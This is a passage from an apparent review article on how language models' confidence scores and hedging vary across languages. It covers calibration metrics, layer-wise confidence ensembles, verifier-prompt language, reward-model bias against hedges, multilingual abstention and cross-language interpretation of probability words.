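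Lower accuracy can raise ECE without any change in how well the scores rank answers, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between a model's average score and its accuracy. If the average score stays at 0.80 while accuracy falls from 0.70 in English to 0.50 in Thai, the smallest possible ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.30.

### Similar ranking at different levels

Xue and colleagues tested models, mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Thai on trivia, school mathematics, common sense and science. GPT-4 translated the English questions and checked whether the versions still matched in meaning, and the researchers dropped questions that repeatedly failed this check. Language experts then approved 94 to 100 per cent of the samples they checked. The figures below are averages over the four tests and three kinds of confidence score: stated percentage, P(True)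 and answer probability.

| Language | GPT-3.5 AUROC | GPT-3.5 ECE | Llama AUROC | Llama ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Chinese | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Japanese | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Thai | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

AUROC stays within 0.04 of the English value in every language, while ECE is up to 0.18 worse. The stated percentages alone show the same contrast: GPT-3.5's had an AUROC of 0.71 in both English and Thai, but an ECE of 0.19 in English and 0.37 in Thai. They ranked the Thai answers as well as the English ones, but taking them literally would have been much more misleading in Thai.

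Xue and colleagues conclude that both models are better calibrated in English than in the other languages, but their results for Llama include exceptions. Llama was as well calibrated in French as in English, and on the mathematics test its stated percentages were worst calibrated in English, with an ECE of 0.50 against 0.35 in French and Thai. The best kind of score also depended on the model. For GPT-3.5, P(True) and stated percentages had AUROCs of about 0.70, against 0.65 for answer probability. For Llama, answer probability reached 0.74, against 0.62 and 0.63 for the other two. A comparison of languages that uses one kind of score on one model may therefore not hold for other scores or models.

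English also has less of an advantage on local knowledge. For 857 questions about the history, geography and culture of places where the five languages are spoken, Llama was generally more accurate when the prompt was in the language of the place. Xue and colleagues then had the model identify which language a question belonged to and answer in that language. Accuracy rose from 78 per cent with the best single language to 79 per cent, and ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.10. The gains are small, but they show that which language gives the most reliable score can depend on the subject of the question.

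### Scores from earlier layers

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a wider gap, and discrimination was also worse outside English. They tested eight open models, most with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on MMMLU, a professional translation of the MMLU test into 14 languages. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.05 in English and 0.23 on average in the other languages, and its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.64. AUROC was higher in English for all eight models. ECE was lower in English for seven, but for Qwen3, whose training text covers 119 languages, the difference was under 0.02.

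Some of these gaps come from models that failed to answer the questions properly. Mistral 7B got 0.1 per cent of the Bengali questions right and 1.6 per cent of the Hindi ones, far below the 25 per cent expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance, yet their averages include such languages. Mistral's accuracy is below 25 per cent in half of the 14 languages in its average. Without them, its average ECE outside English falls from 0.34 to 0.26, close to its English value of 0.24. Llama's gap hardly changes, since only its Chinese result is below chance.

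Another problem is that Llama's reported average confidence, 0.24 in Japanese and 0.23 in Chinese, is lower than Zhou and colleagues' definition allows. They define confidence as the highest of the four options' probabilities, which add up to 1, so it cannot be below 0.25. The reported figures are probably the chosen letter's share of the probability of all possible next words. If so, some of the model's apparent doubt in Japanese was probability given to words other than the four letters. ECE was also lower in English under two other ways of scoring the options, but by only 0.07 and 0.06, compared with nearly 0.19 under the main method. These two methods are a weak check because accuracy outside English was close to guessing under both.

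To find where the scores go wrong, Zhou and colleagues examined the models layer by layer. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. The model normally converts only the last layer's numbers into word probabilities. The researchers applied the same conversion to every layer and recorded the probability each one gave to the model's final answer. The answer did not change, so accuracy stayed the same.

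In English, ECE fell with depth and was lowest at the last layer, but in most other languages it was lowest a few layers earlier and then rose. Using layer 29 instead of the last layer cut Llama's ECE by more than 0.13 in German and 0.16 in Hindi. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the last layers specialise in English output, which worsens calibration in other languages. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it by changing the training.

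Their method, Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble (LACE), uses the earlier layers as follows:

1. Run the model on about 1,000 questions with known answers in one language, and calculate the ECE at each layer.
2. Keep every layer whose ECE is lower than that of the last layer.
3. For a new question in that language, average the word probabilities from the layers kept.
4. Use the average probability of the model's final answer as the confidence score.
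5. If desired, adjust the score with a correction fitted to the labelled questions in that language. One such correction, isotonic regression, learns a rising curve from scores to observed accuracy.

The results below are for MMMLU. Aya is a model that its developers built for many languages.

| Source of the score | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.224 | 0.641 | 0.244 | 0.683 |
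| Last layer, one correction for all languages | 0.202 | 0.635 | 0.092 | 0.681 |
| Best single layer for all languages | 0.143 | 0.714 | 0.176 | 0.667 |
| LACE without correction | 0.060 | 0.729 | 0.114 | 0.684 |
| LACE with a correction for each language | 0.031 | 0.691 | 0.035 | 0.671 |

For Llama, LACE improves both measures, so the earlier layers contain information about correctness that the last layer's score lacks. The same holds for Llama 3.1 70B, whose ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.06 while its AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.79.

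For Aya, AUROC hardly changes. Aya was overconfident, with an average score of about 0.77 and an accuracy of 49 per cent, and LACE seems mainly to have lowered its scores. An ordinary correction of the last layer did this slightly better than LACE without a correction. Zhou and colleagues fitted the last layer's correction to all languages together but LACE's correction to each language separately, so some of LACE's final advantage may come from treating languages separately rather than from the choice of layers. Fitting a separate last-layer correction for each language would settle this.

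LACE requires no further training, but it needs labelled questions in every language and access to the model's layers. With 500 questions per language it selected nearly the same layers as with 1,000, but with 100 the overlap fell to about half. It can also make English scores worse. On mathematics problems that Llama answered in its own words, LACE raised ECE in English from 0.15 to 0.18, although it halved the average ECE in other languages from 0.38 to 0.19.

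On similar mathematics problems, Llama's ECE with P(True) was 0.11 in English and averaged 0.13 in other languages, compared with 0.19 and 0.43 with answer probability. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small gap with P(True) to the verifier prompt, which was in English regardless of the question's language. That cannot be the whole explanation, because P(True) still left a gap of 0.13 on general-knowledge questions. To measure the effect of the prompt's language, researchers have to change it while keeping the question and answer fixed.

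### Varying the three languages separately

In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (October 2026), Yeom, Sok and colleagues varied the language of the question, the language requested for the answer and the language of the verifier prompt among English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. Each model answered each question 36 times, once for every combination of question and answer language, and then judged each answer under six verifier prompts, one in each language. They tested ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 960 questions in each of three tests, which produced about a million answers and six million P(True) scores.

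The three tests were MMMLU, a new set of questions on local knowledge modelled on the one in *MlingConf*, and the trivia collection that Krause and colleagues had used. Average AUROC was 0.82 on trivia, 0.80 on local knowledge and 0.69 on MMMLU, so the models' confidence scores were useful for telling right answers from wrong ones across many combinations of languages. The scores were poorly calibrated on all three tests, with ECE between 0.27 and 0.37.

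The language that most affected accuracy varied by test. On MMMLU, it was the question language. Accuracy was 0.198 higher for English questions than for Hindi ones, while the requested answer language made a difference of at most 0.026. The model only had to choose a letter and add a short justification, so the requested language had little chance to affect its choice. On local knowledge, the answer language mattered more than the question language, and on trivia both mattered. If a test switches the question, answer and prompt languages together, researchers cannot tell which one caused a drop in accuracy.

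Matching the answer language to the question language or the verifier language raised AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.03 on trivia and local knowledge, with gains in nine or ten of the ten models. On local knowledge, the estimated total gain when all three languages match is about 0.026, roughly the same as from a single match, so the gains are not additive. On MMMLU, the effects were much smaller and could be due to chance.

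Matching the answer language in this way did not improve calibration on trivia or local knowledge. Most estimates showed slightly higher expected calibration error (ECE), but results varied too much between models for a firm conclusion. Matching the languages may therefore make scores slightly better at ranking answers, but these results give no reason to expect that answers scored 0.8 will be correct closer to 80 per cent of the time.

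Changing only the language of the verification prompt shifted average ECE by up to 0.04 for the same answers. French prompts gave the lowest ECE on all three tests, and Korean or Chinese prompts gave the highest. Individual scores could shift much more. One model, asked in English when the Great Fire of London occurred, answered correctly in French. Its P(True) for that answer was 1.00 under English and French prompts, 0.18 under Korean, 0.03 under Japanese, and practically zero under Chinese and Hindi. Yeom and colleagues chose this extreme case because it had the widest range among 109 reviewed answers. They also kept the words "True" and "False" in English in every prompt, because the equivalents in other languages often span several tokens. Prompts in other languages therefore required an English reply, and this unusual mixture may explain part of the effect.

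A shift of 0.04 is enough to change how models rank. When only the verifier language changed from English to the other five, Llama 3.2 3B fell from second to ninth of ten models on average expected calibration error (ECE). Six pairs of models swapped places by margins too large for the choice of questions to explain.

A lower ECE does not by itself mean that a confidence score is more useful. When Yeom and colleagues changed one setting in the prompt format of Qwen3-8B, its typical P(True) dropped from almost 1 to about 0.52. ECE improved from 0.24 to 0.14 because half the model's answers were right and nearly all the new scores were close to one half. But AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.57, so the scores were barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones.

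### Errors in marking and translation

Calculating AUROC and ECE requires knowing which answers are correct. Yeom and colleagues first had a language model, M-Prometheus-14B, mark the answers, then compared its marks with those of human reviewers on a sample. On MMMLU, M-Prometheus accepted 66 per cent of the sampled answers, while the reviewers accepted only 38 per cent. The reviewers were strict about wrong justifications, but M-Prometheus also accepted 55 answers in which the chosen option was plainly wrong. Yeom and colleagues therefore rescored MMMLU by comparing the chosen letter with the answer key, which matched the reviewers' judgement of the option in 98 per cent of cases.

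With the judge's marks, the accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions would have been 0.038 instead of 0.198, and these models would have seemed to work almost as well with Hindi questions as with English ones. Requests for English answers would have ranked last instead of first, and confident wrong answers would have looked well calibrated.

The judge was better at marking free answers, so the researchers kept it for trivia and local knowledge. It was too strict on these, and more so in some languages than in others. On local knowledge, its acceptance rate matched the reviewers' when the requested language was English or Korean, but was 11 percentage points lower for Chinese and 14 lower for Hindi. These figures are rough, because each is based on about 50 answers and one reviewer. An error of that size could still produce an apparent difference in ECE between languages where none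 exists. It cannot explain the effect of the verifier language, because each answer keeps the same mark under all six prompts.

Translation has the opposite effect on MMMLU, making some questions harder or impossible to answer. Reviewers found major defects in 38 of 144 sampled items, but only one in each of the other two tests. In 23 of the 38, the options no longer matched the originals, for instance because fractions had turned into dates. Up to 10 of the 24 items checked in Chinese and in Hindi were defective, compared with 2 of 24 in English. Yeom and colleagues therefore treat the 0.198 gap between English and Hindi as an upper limit on the effect of the question's language.

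The defects also matter for the results of Zhou and colleagues. They chose MMMLU partly because people had translated it, and their main gap between English and other languages comes from it. If a damaged answer option makes the official answer wrong, a model that is confident in the true answer counts as overconfident. A model could therefore appear badly calibrated in Hindi because of defects in the test, though the samples are too small to show how much of the gap comes from translation.

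### Answers in the wrong language

Models often did not answer in the requested language. In the reviewed sample, 61 per cent of answers were in the requested language, 15 per cent were in a different one, 10 per cent mixed languages, and most of the rest were too short to tell, such as a single letter. Models complied least often with requests for English, at 34 per cent, probably because the question was usually in another language.

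If a model is asked to answer in Korean but answers in English, the researcher records an English answer under Korean. On trivia, English questions raised accuracy by 0.117 when the requested answer language was not English, but by 0.081 among answers that were in the requested language. The same filter increased the advantage of answering in English, for questions in other languages, from 0.083 to 0.135. Part of the apparent benefit of English questions therefore came from models answering in English when asked for another language. The filtered figures could still be biased, because the questions on which a model keeps to the requested language may be easier or harder than the rest.

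### One cut-off for several languages

Differences in score levels between languages matter in practice when a system treats all languages alike. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, studied a common way to save money, in which a small model answers every question and passes those it is least sure of to a larger one. They tested three pairs of open models, the largest with about 4 billion parameters, in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The confidence score was the difference in probability between the small model's first and second choices.

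When the system passed half the questions to the larger model, choosing them by confidence score gave 1.4 to 5.6 points higher accuracy than choosing at random on reading comprehension and topic classification. It brought no consistent gain on a harder test of knowledge and reasoning, because the small models' wrong answers often had high confidence scores. Even where the scores worked, ranking all the questions together meant that the share passed to the larger model differed by up to 30 points between languages. Hossen and colleagues removed this difference, with little loss of overall accuracy, by ranking the questions within each language and passing on the same share from each.

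## How training shapes hedging in each language

Corrections such as LACE improve a model's confidence scores but do not change its wording, which comes from training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers and, in preference tuning, adjust it further towards answers that people prefer. Differences in hedging between languages could arise at any of these stages, and the main explanations make different predictions.

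| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the training text | A model hedges about as often in each language as its training text does, even before tuning, and in the same places as the writers, whether or not it has the answer. |
| Preference tuning | Hedging changes when developers tune the model, by an amount that depends on what raters of each language like. |
| Transfer from English | Hedging in other languages resembles hedging in English, most of all in models trained mainly on English. |

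### Imitation of the training text

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. The model is tiny by current standards, with 318 million parameters. It was trained on 1.56 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from histories, Confucian and Buddhist works, medical books and poetry. The researchers did not tune it afterwards, so any hedging had to come from this text.

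They first tested whether the model's predictions differ for fact and invention. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a passage. For a passage of N tokens, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) ).

Across three sets of 92 prompts, the model's average perplexity was 31 for real historical events, 75 for invented events, and 133 for fictional deeds attributed to real people, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flying. The model's probabilities therefore contain information about which events are real.

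To measure hedging, the researchers generated 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt and searched them for set phrases. These included statements of ignorance such as *bù zhī* ("do not know") and *wèi wén* ("have not heard"), humble formulas such as *chén yú* ("this foolish minister"), rhetorical questions such as *ān zhī* ("how could one know?"), and equivocations such as *huò yuē* ("some say"). The hedging rate was 8.3 per cent for questions of a kind found in the classical texts and 3.5 per cent for other questions. The model answered one of these other questions, "What is the internet?", in the style of a Qing dynasty decree about manufacturing.

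Chen and colleagues attribute the higher rate on familiar questions to courtesy. Officials in the histories often say "this foolish minister does not know" and then give detailed, confident advice. The model repeats the phrase when a question resembles those exchanges, but has no such pattern to follow for questions about the internet. The researchers call the difference only suggestive because the two rates are averages over seven snapshots of a single training run, which are not independent. A search for *bù zhī* also catches sentences about a general who did not know something, in which the narrator expresses no doubt.

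The comparison models were four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 English model, and three Japanese models of the same design from the company rinna. The English test had 10 familiar questions and 20 outside the model's knowledge, and the Japanese test had five of each, with 30 continuations per question. The English markers included "I don't know", "not sure", "perhaps" and "unknown".

| Model | Parameters | Markers, familiar questions (%) | Markers, outside questions (%) |
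|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318 million | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| rinna Small | 110 million | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| rinna Medium | 336 million | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| rinna 1B | 1.3 billion | 0.7 | 0.0 |

No model hedged significantly more on the outside questions, but with so few questions, only a large difference would have been significant. The Japanese rate of 0.7 per cent is one continuation out of 150. The two smaller Japanese models also had higher perplexity on real history than on invented history, so they had no useful internal signal that hedging could reflect.

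Chen and colleagues conclude that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model hedges, but their evidence does not establish this, because the models differ in size, test questions and type of training text as well as in language. GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked on Reddit, and the rinna models on Wikipedia and other web text. Hedges are common in Japanese conversation, but the rinna models hardly hedged, probably because encyclopaedias contain few hedges. If imitation is the cause, a model's hedging depends on its training text, which may differ greatly from how people talk.

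Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o used the most hedges in Japanese and the most boosters in Mandarin. This could also be explained by the model imitating its training text, but until someone counts the markers in that text, almost any pattern would fit that explanation. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models on text in the same language, with more hedges in one model's text than in the other's.

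### Preference tuning

Preference tuning usually starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose, and developers then train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chen and colleagues argue that models need a training signal of this kind before they will say "I don't know", but they infer this from small models trained without one and tested no model trained with RLHF. There is evidence that RLHF has made models hedge less in English.

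*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) compared three GPT-3 models: the base model, a version fine-tuned on instructions, and one also trained with RLHF. The first two produced more hedges than boosters, but the RLHF model produced more boosters. Llama 2's chat version also shifted toward boosters compared with its base version, though that comparison cannot separate the effects of fine-tuning and RLHF.

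They then gave an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project 183 question-and-answer pairs about capital cities, worded in 30 ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In the preference data used to train the model, hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of the texts people rejected and 4.47 per cent of those they chose. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95 per cent against 2.72. The raters therefore preferred plain wording to confident phrases, and hedged texts did worst in paired comparisons.

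The gap of about half a percentage point is small, and some of it may come from hedged answers being worse in other ways. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by changing only the wording of the answer. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" in five reward models, including recent high-performing ones. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6 per cent on average.

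Both studies used English, and no one seems to have published a test of this bias in another language. Researchers could build one from the preference pairs in *M-RewardBench (2024)*, which covers 23 languages. However, its reference labels come from an English benchmark, and a native speaker disagreed with them on some Indonesian examples. Such labels would be a poor guide to how Japanese raters judge a polite *to omou* ("I think").

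If Japanese raters do penalise hedges less, preference tuning could also explain why GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese. Comparing base and tuned versions of one model in both languages would help to distinguish this explanation from imitation. If imitation is the cause, the difference should already exist in the base model. Krause and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, the RLHF version in the GPT-3 comparison, almost never hedged in any of six languages. English preferences may have affected its hedging in German and Hindi, but testing this would also require a comparison with the base model.

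### Transfer from English

Most evidence for transfer concerns words in general. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) examined the inner layers of four open models while they wrote in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. The researchers decoded each layer into its most likely word and checked whether the English equivalent of each written word appeared in those layers. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but *du* ("of the") and *le* ("the") did not. In Mandarin, the share of words that appeared in English first ranged from 41 per cent in Aya-23, trained on 23 languages, to 71 per cent in Gemma 2, which had the least multilingual training of the four.

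Schut and colleagues found that nouns and verbs often had English precursors, while prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did in Aya and Llama. They did not report on hedges separately. If hedges follow the same pattern, English would influence phrases built on a verb, such as *ich denke* ("I think"), more than particles like German *wohl* or endings like Turkish *-miş*, but nobody seems to have checked this.

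The inner layers of multilingual models do not always favour English. *Lost in Multilinguality (2025)* found mostly English words in the middle and upper layers of Llama 2, but a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages in those of BLOOM. In Llama 3 8B, *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis (2025)* found that sentences in five languages converge on a shared representation in the middle layers, to different degrees, and separate again towards the end. The final layers could therefore choose a certainty marker that suits the language even if the earlier layers work largely in English. *Separating Syntax from Language (2026)* cites work showing that multilingual models tend to prefer English-like constructions in their output. This is more relevant to hedging, but it does not measure hedging directly.

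GPT-4o hedged far more often in Japanese than in English, which is evidence against English hedging habits carrying over completely. Differences in how raters labeled "I think" probably explain only part of the gap. English may still have a weaker influence on which phrases a model chooses or how often it hedges unprompted.

A model's internal signal of whether a question has an answer may also be similar across languages. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions based on true premises and questions based on false ones, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" (OpenAI released it). The researchers trained simple classifiers to distinguish the two kinds using a model's internal numbers, then tested each classifier in other languages. With Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier trained on English was right 89 per cent of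 the time in English and 79 per cent in Khmer. A linear conversion between the two languages' numbers nearly closed such gaps. The signal is therefore largely common to the languages, but a model can have it and still answer a question without pointing out the false premise.

### Prompts that ask for doubt

To see how much of this information the models used in their answers, Xiao and colleagues added a hint that the premise might be false. The table gives the models' percentage scores on false-premise questions.

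| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | with hint | Qwen2.5-72B | with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.6 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| Chinese | 36.1 | 45.6 | 60.5 | 70.8 |
| Vietnamese | 19.7 | 44.2 | 61.9 | 68.0 |
| Thai | 19.7 | 32.7 | 55.1 | 67.4 |
| Indonesian | 22.5 | 38.1 | 59.2 | 72.8 |
| Malay | 19.1 | 37.4 | 55.8 | 73.5 |
| Khmer | 8.2 | 11.6 | 33.3 | 44.9 |
| Lao | 0.7 | 2.0 | 31.3 | 38.1 |

The hint helped in every language, but it did little for the smaller model in Khmer and Lao, where users need help most. The scores also leave out questions with true premises, which a model too quick to reject premises might get wrong. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, models made a similar mistake by rejecting solvable problems in French and Greek.

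Asking for markers of certainty in English has a similar drawback. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Only 5 per cent of answers to an ordinary prompt had a marker, compared with 65 per cent when the prompt asked for one. Boosted answers were right 53 per cent of the time and hedged ones 32 per cent, so the markers helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, but almost half of the boosted answers were still wrong.

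A developer could try to correct this by making a table of how much confidence each phrase stands for in a given model. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found that such a table does not carry over well between tasks. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimated a model's confidence in an answer from how many of its other answers to the same question agreed. For GPT-5, a phrase's average confidence on one set of questions differed from its confidence on new questions of the same kind by 0.11, and on a different task by 0.26. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the differences were 0.08 and 0.12. Liu and Cohan leave other cultural settings to future work, but a table built on English phrases would probably need at least as much correction in another language.

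### Rewards for expressing doubt

Researchers can also change the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards (2025)* has the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer, and combines a point for a right answer with a penalty for misplaced confidence, the Brier score. In the simplest version, with *x* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = x − (q − x)².

Rewards for correctness alone do not penalize confident guesses. Under a reward that also scores confidence, a model that states confidence *q* in an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of p² − (q − p)². It maximizes this reward by stating its true chance of being right and by being right more often. Training with this reward substantially improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, but it targets the stated scores, not the choice between words like "maybe" and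 "definitely".

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly (2026)* comes closer to studying wording by training small models to add a marker when they are uncertain. A right answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earns 0 with the marker and −2 without. Leaving aside an extra penalty for overuse, adding the marker raises the expected score when 3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p), which means the chance of being right, p, is below 57 per cent. Under an earlier set of rewards (5, 1, 0 and −1, in the same order), the threshold was 20 per cent. The change raised the share of wrong answers that carried the marker from 61 to 76 per cent.

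With the later rewards, Llama 3.1 8B was wrong in 67 per cent of the answers it marked and 34 per cent of those it did not. In Rathi and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, the same model's boosters and hedges carried almost no information about correctness. Training therefore seems able to link a model's expressions of certainty to its correctness, which examples in a prompt did not do. However, the two experiments used different questions, and the result with the later rewards comes from a single training run. It also does not show whether a model trained in one language would use the marker as well in another.

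Fein and colleagues instead corrected the reward model, without retraining it. They averaged its internal numbers for hedged answers and for direct ones, and took the difference as a direction *p* of length 1. They then removed that direction from the numbers *h* for each new answer:

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

All five reward models then penalised hedges less. They still scored direct wording higher on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, and scored hedged wording higher on the rest. The hedges and test questions were in English. For Japanese or Turkish, researchers would have to find the direction again or show that the English one works. In Japanese, the same method might remove a preference about politeness along with one about doubt.

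Fine-tuning on translations can strengthen the shared internal signal. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate questions from Khmer into English, without telling it which ones had answers. The classifiers' average accuracy across eight languages rose by 2.3 per cent, to 88 per cent. The classifiers use the model's internal numbers, so developers would still have to turn the signal into a warning or hedge that users can see.

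### Declining to answer in several languages

The broadest multilingual attempt works by prompting and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and Aya-13B with this procedure:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It writes three reviews of its answer, each in a different language related to that of the question.
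3. It reads the reviews and judges whether its answer is true or false.
4. If it judges the answer false, it declines to answer.

The table shows results on translated MMLU questions. The score is the share of questions on which the model either answered correctly or declined to answer when its answer was wrong. The eight high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, include German, Chinese and Vietnamese. The seven low-resource languages are Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada.

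| Language of the reviews | GPT-4, high-resource | GPT-4, low-resource | Aya, high-resource | Aya, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the question | 0.728 | 0.613 | 0.512 | 0.551 |
| English | 0.789 | 0.617 | 0.611 | 0.599 |
| Three random languages | 0.698 | 0.631 | 0.540 | 0.583 |
| Three related languages | 0.785 | 0.678 | 0.631 | 0.635 |

Reviews in related languages worked best for low-resource questions, with gains of up to 9.2 per cent over the strongest existing method. They disagreed with one another more often than reviews in a single language did, and the model's decisions were most accurate when they disagreed. For high-resource questions, GPT-4 did just as well with English reviews. The scores are hard to compare between languages because they depend on accuracy. For example, a model that gets 30 per cent of its answers right would score 0.70 by declining every question.

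Methods that worked in English often failed in other languages. When Feng and colleagues asked Aya to state its confidence, it gave nearly the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question in low-resource languages. An approach based on instruction tuning scored 35 per cent lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. A system also cannot decide in English whether to answer a question and apply that decision in every language. Of the questions the model declined in at least one of three related languages, it declined 74.5 per cent in at least two, but for three unrelated languages the figure was 48.1 per cent.

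In one comparison, choosing the related languages by cultural closeness instead of an average of linguistic features raised the score for low-resource languages from 0.44 to 0.53. Having Aya, the more multilingual model, review GPT-4's answers raised the score for low-resource languages from 0.678 to 0.715, but lowered the score for German from 0.852 to 0.788. A developer would therefore have to choose both the reviewing model and the languages of the reviews separately for each language.

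## What probability words mean to people and models in different languages

Even if a model hedged only the answers it was likely to get wrong, readers would still have to judge how much doubt each hedge expresses. Bilingual dictionaries match "likely" or "probably" with German *wahrscheinlich*, French *probablement* and Mandarin *kěnéng*, but speakers of the four languages may have different probabilities in mind. To measure this, researchers ask people to give each phrase a number, usually from 0 to 100 per cent, and compare the distributions of answers. They can ask a language model the same question.

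### Disagreement within one language

Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, surveyed 881 Dutch speakers on 29 phrases. Each phrase appeared in an everyday sentence, such as "It is likely that this hotel is fully booked", and people moved a slider to the percentage they thought the phrase meant. People's expectations about an event affect their answers. For example, they would probably take "likely" to mean a higher chance of rain next June in Manchester than in Barcelona. The researchers therefore rotated the phrases through twelve sentences about events that people have no strong expectations about.

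In a Dutch survey, answers for most phrases covered a range of 30 to 40 percentage points, and those for *vermoedelijk* ("probable") ran from 40 to 95 per cent. People agreed closely only on extreme words such as "always" and "impossible". Training in statistics made little difference. The averages for 226 statisticians and 655 other people were never more than four points apart, and answers varied widely in both groups. Most respondents were highly educated, and many came to the survey through Twitter, so answers across the whole Dutch population would probably vary even more.

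The averages for opposite phrases did not add up to 100 per cent. For example, *waarschijnlijk* ("likely") averaged 75 per cent and *onwaarschijnlijk* ("unlikely") 16 per cent, a total of 91. The average for *waarschijnlijk* is close to the 72 per cent that Lichtenstein and Newman found for "likely" in a 1967 English study. But Willems and colleagues do not conclude that Dutch phrases mean the same as their English translations, because averages for the same phrase vary too much between English studies.

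### Icon arrays in five languages

*Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison, 2022) used pictures instead of percentages. The researchers told participants about a game in which drawing an orange tile wins a prize, and showed them a grid of 100 grey tiles, known as an icon array. Participants then coloured as many tiles orange as a phrase such as "highly likely" suggested. The study included 50 native speakers each of English, French, German, Mandarin and Arabic.

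Three native speakers of each language first translated the 18 English phrases. All three agreed on eight phrases in French and eight in German, but only three in Arabic and one in Mandarin. For eight phrases, the Mandarin translators each gave a different translation. Mandarin speakers the researchers consulted suggested that whole groups of words correspond across the two languages, so *kěnéng*, *dàgài* and *yěxǔ* can each mean "probable" or "likely". The German translators repeatedly used *unwahrscheinlich* for both "unlikely" and "improbable". When translators disagreed, the researchers took the majority's choice or had them discuss the phrase until they agreed.

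The table shows how many more or fewer tiles participants coloured, on average, than English speakers did for the original phrase. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| English | French | German | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| highly likely | *fort probable*: – | *sehr wahrscheinlich*: +11 | *jí yǒu kěnéng*: +13 |
| probable | *probable*: – | *wahrscheinlich*: – | *kěnéng*: −22 |
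| likely | *possible*: −20 | *möglich*: −26 | *huòxǔ*: −24 |
| probably | *probablement*: – | *vermutlich*: – | *yěxǔ*: −25 |

The French and German gaps for "likely" mostly reflect the translators' choice of *possible* and *möglich*, which mean "possible". The closer equivalents *probablement* and *wahrscheinlich* did not differ significantly from "probably" and "probable". With 50 people per language, however, the study could not have established a gap smaller than about nine points for these words.

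The Mandarin gaps are harder to attribute to the translators, because *kěnéng* is a standard translation of "probable". On average, Mandarin speakers coloured fewer than 55 tiles for *kěnéng*, *huòxǔ* and *yěxǔ*. They coloured more tiles for *jí yǒu kěnéng* than English speakers did for "highly likely", so the difference between *kěnéng* and *jí yǒu kěnéng* was about 36 points larger than the difference between "probable" and "highly likely".

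Seven of the 18 Mandarin phrases differed significantly from the English, more than in any other language. The strangest was *nányǐ zhìxìn*, "hard to believe", the translation of "implausible". Drawings for it formed two clusters, and the middle half of them spanned 91 points, perhaps because some people took it to mean "incredibly good". The Arabic words for "probable" and "probably" differed by 15 and 10 points, but Rakotondravony and colleagues describe them as higher than the English in one passage and lower in another.

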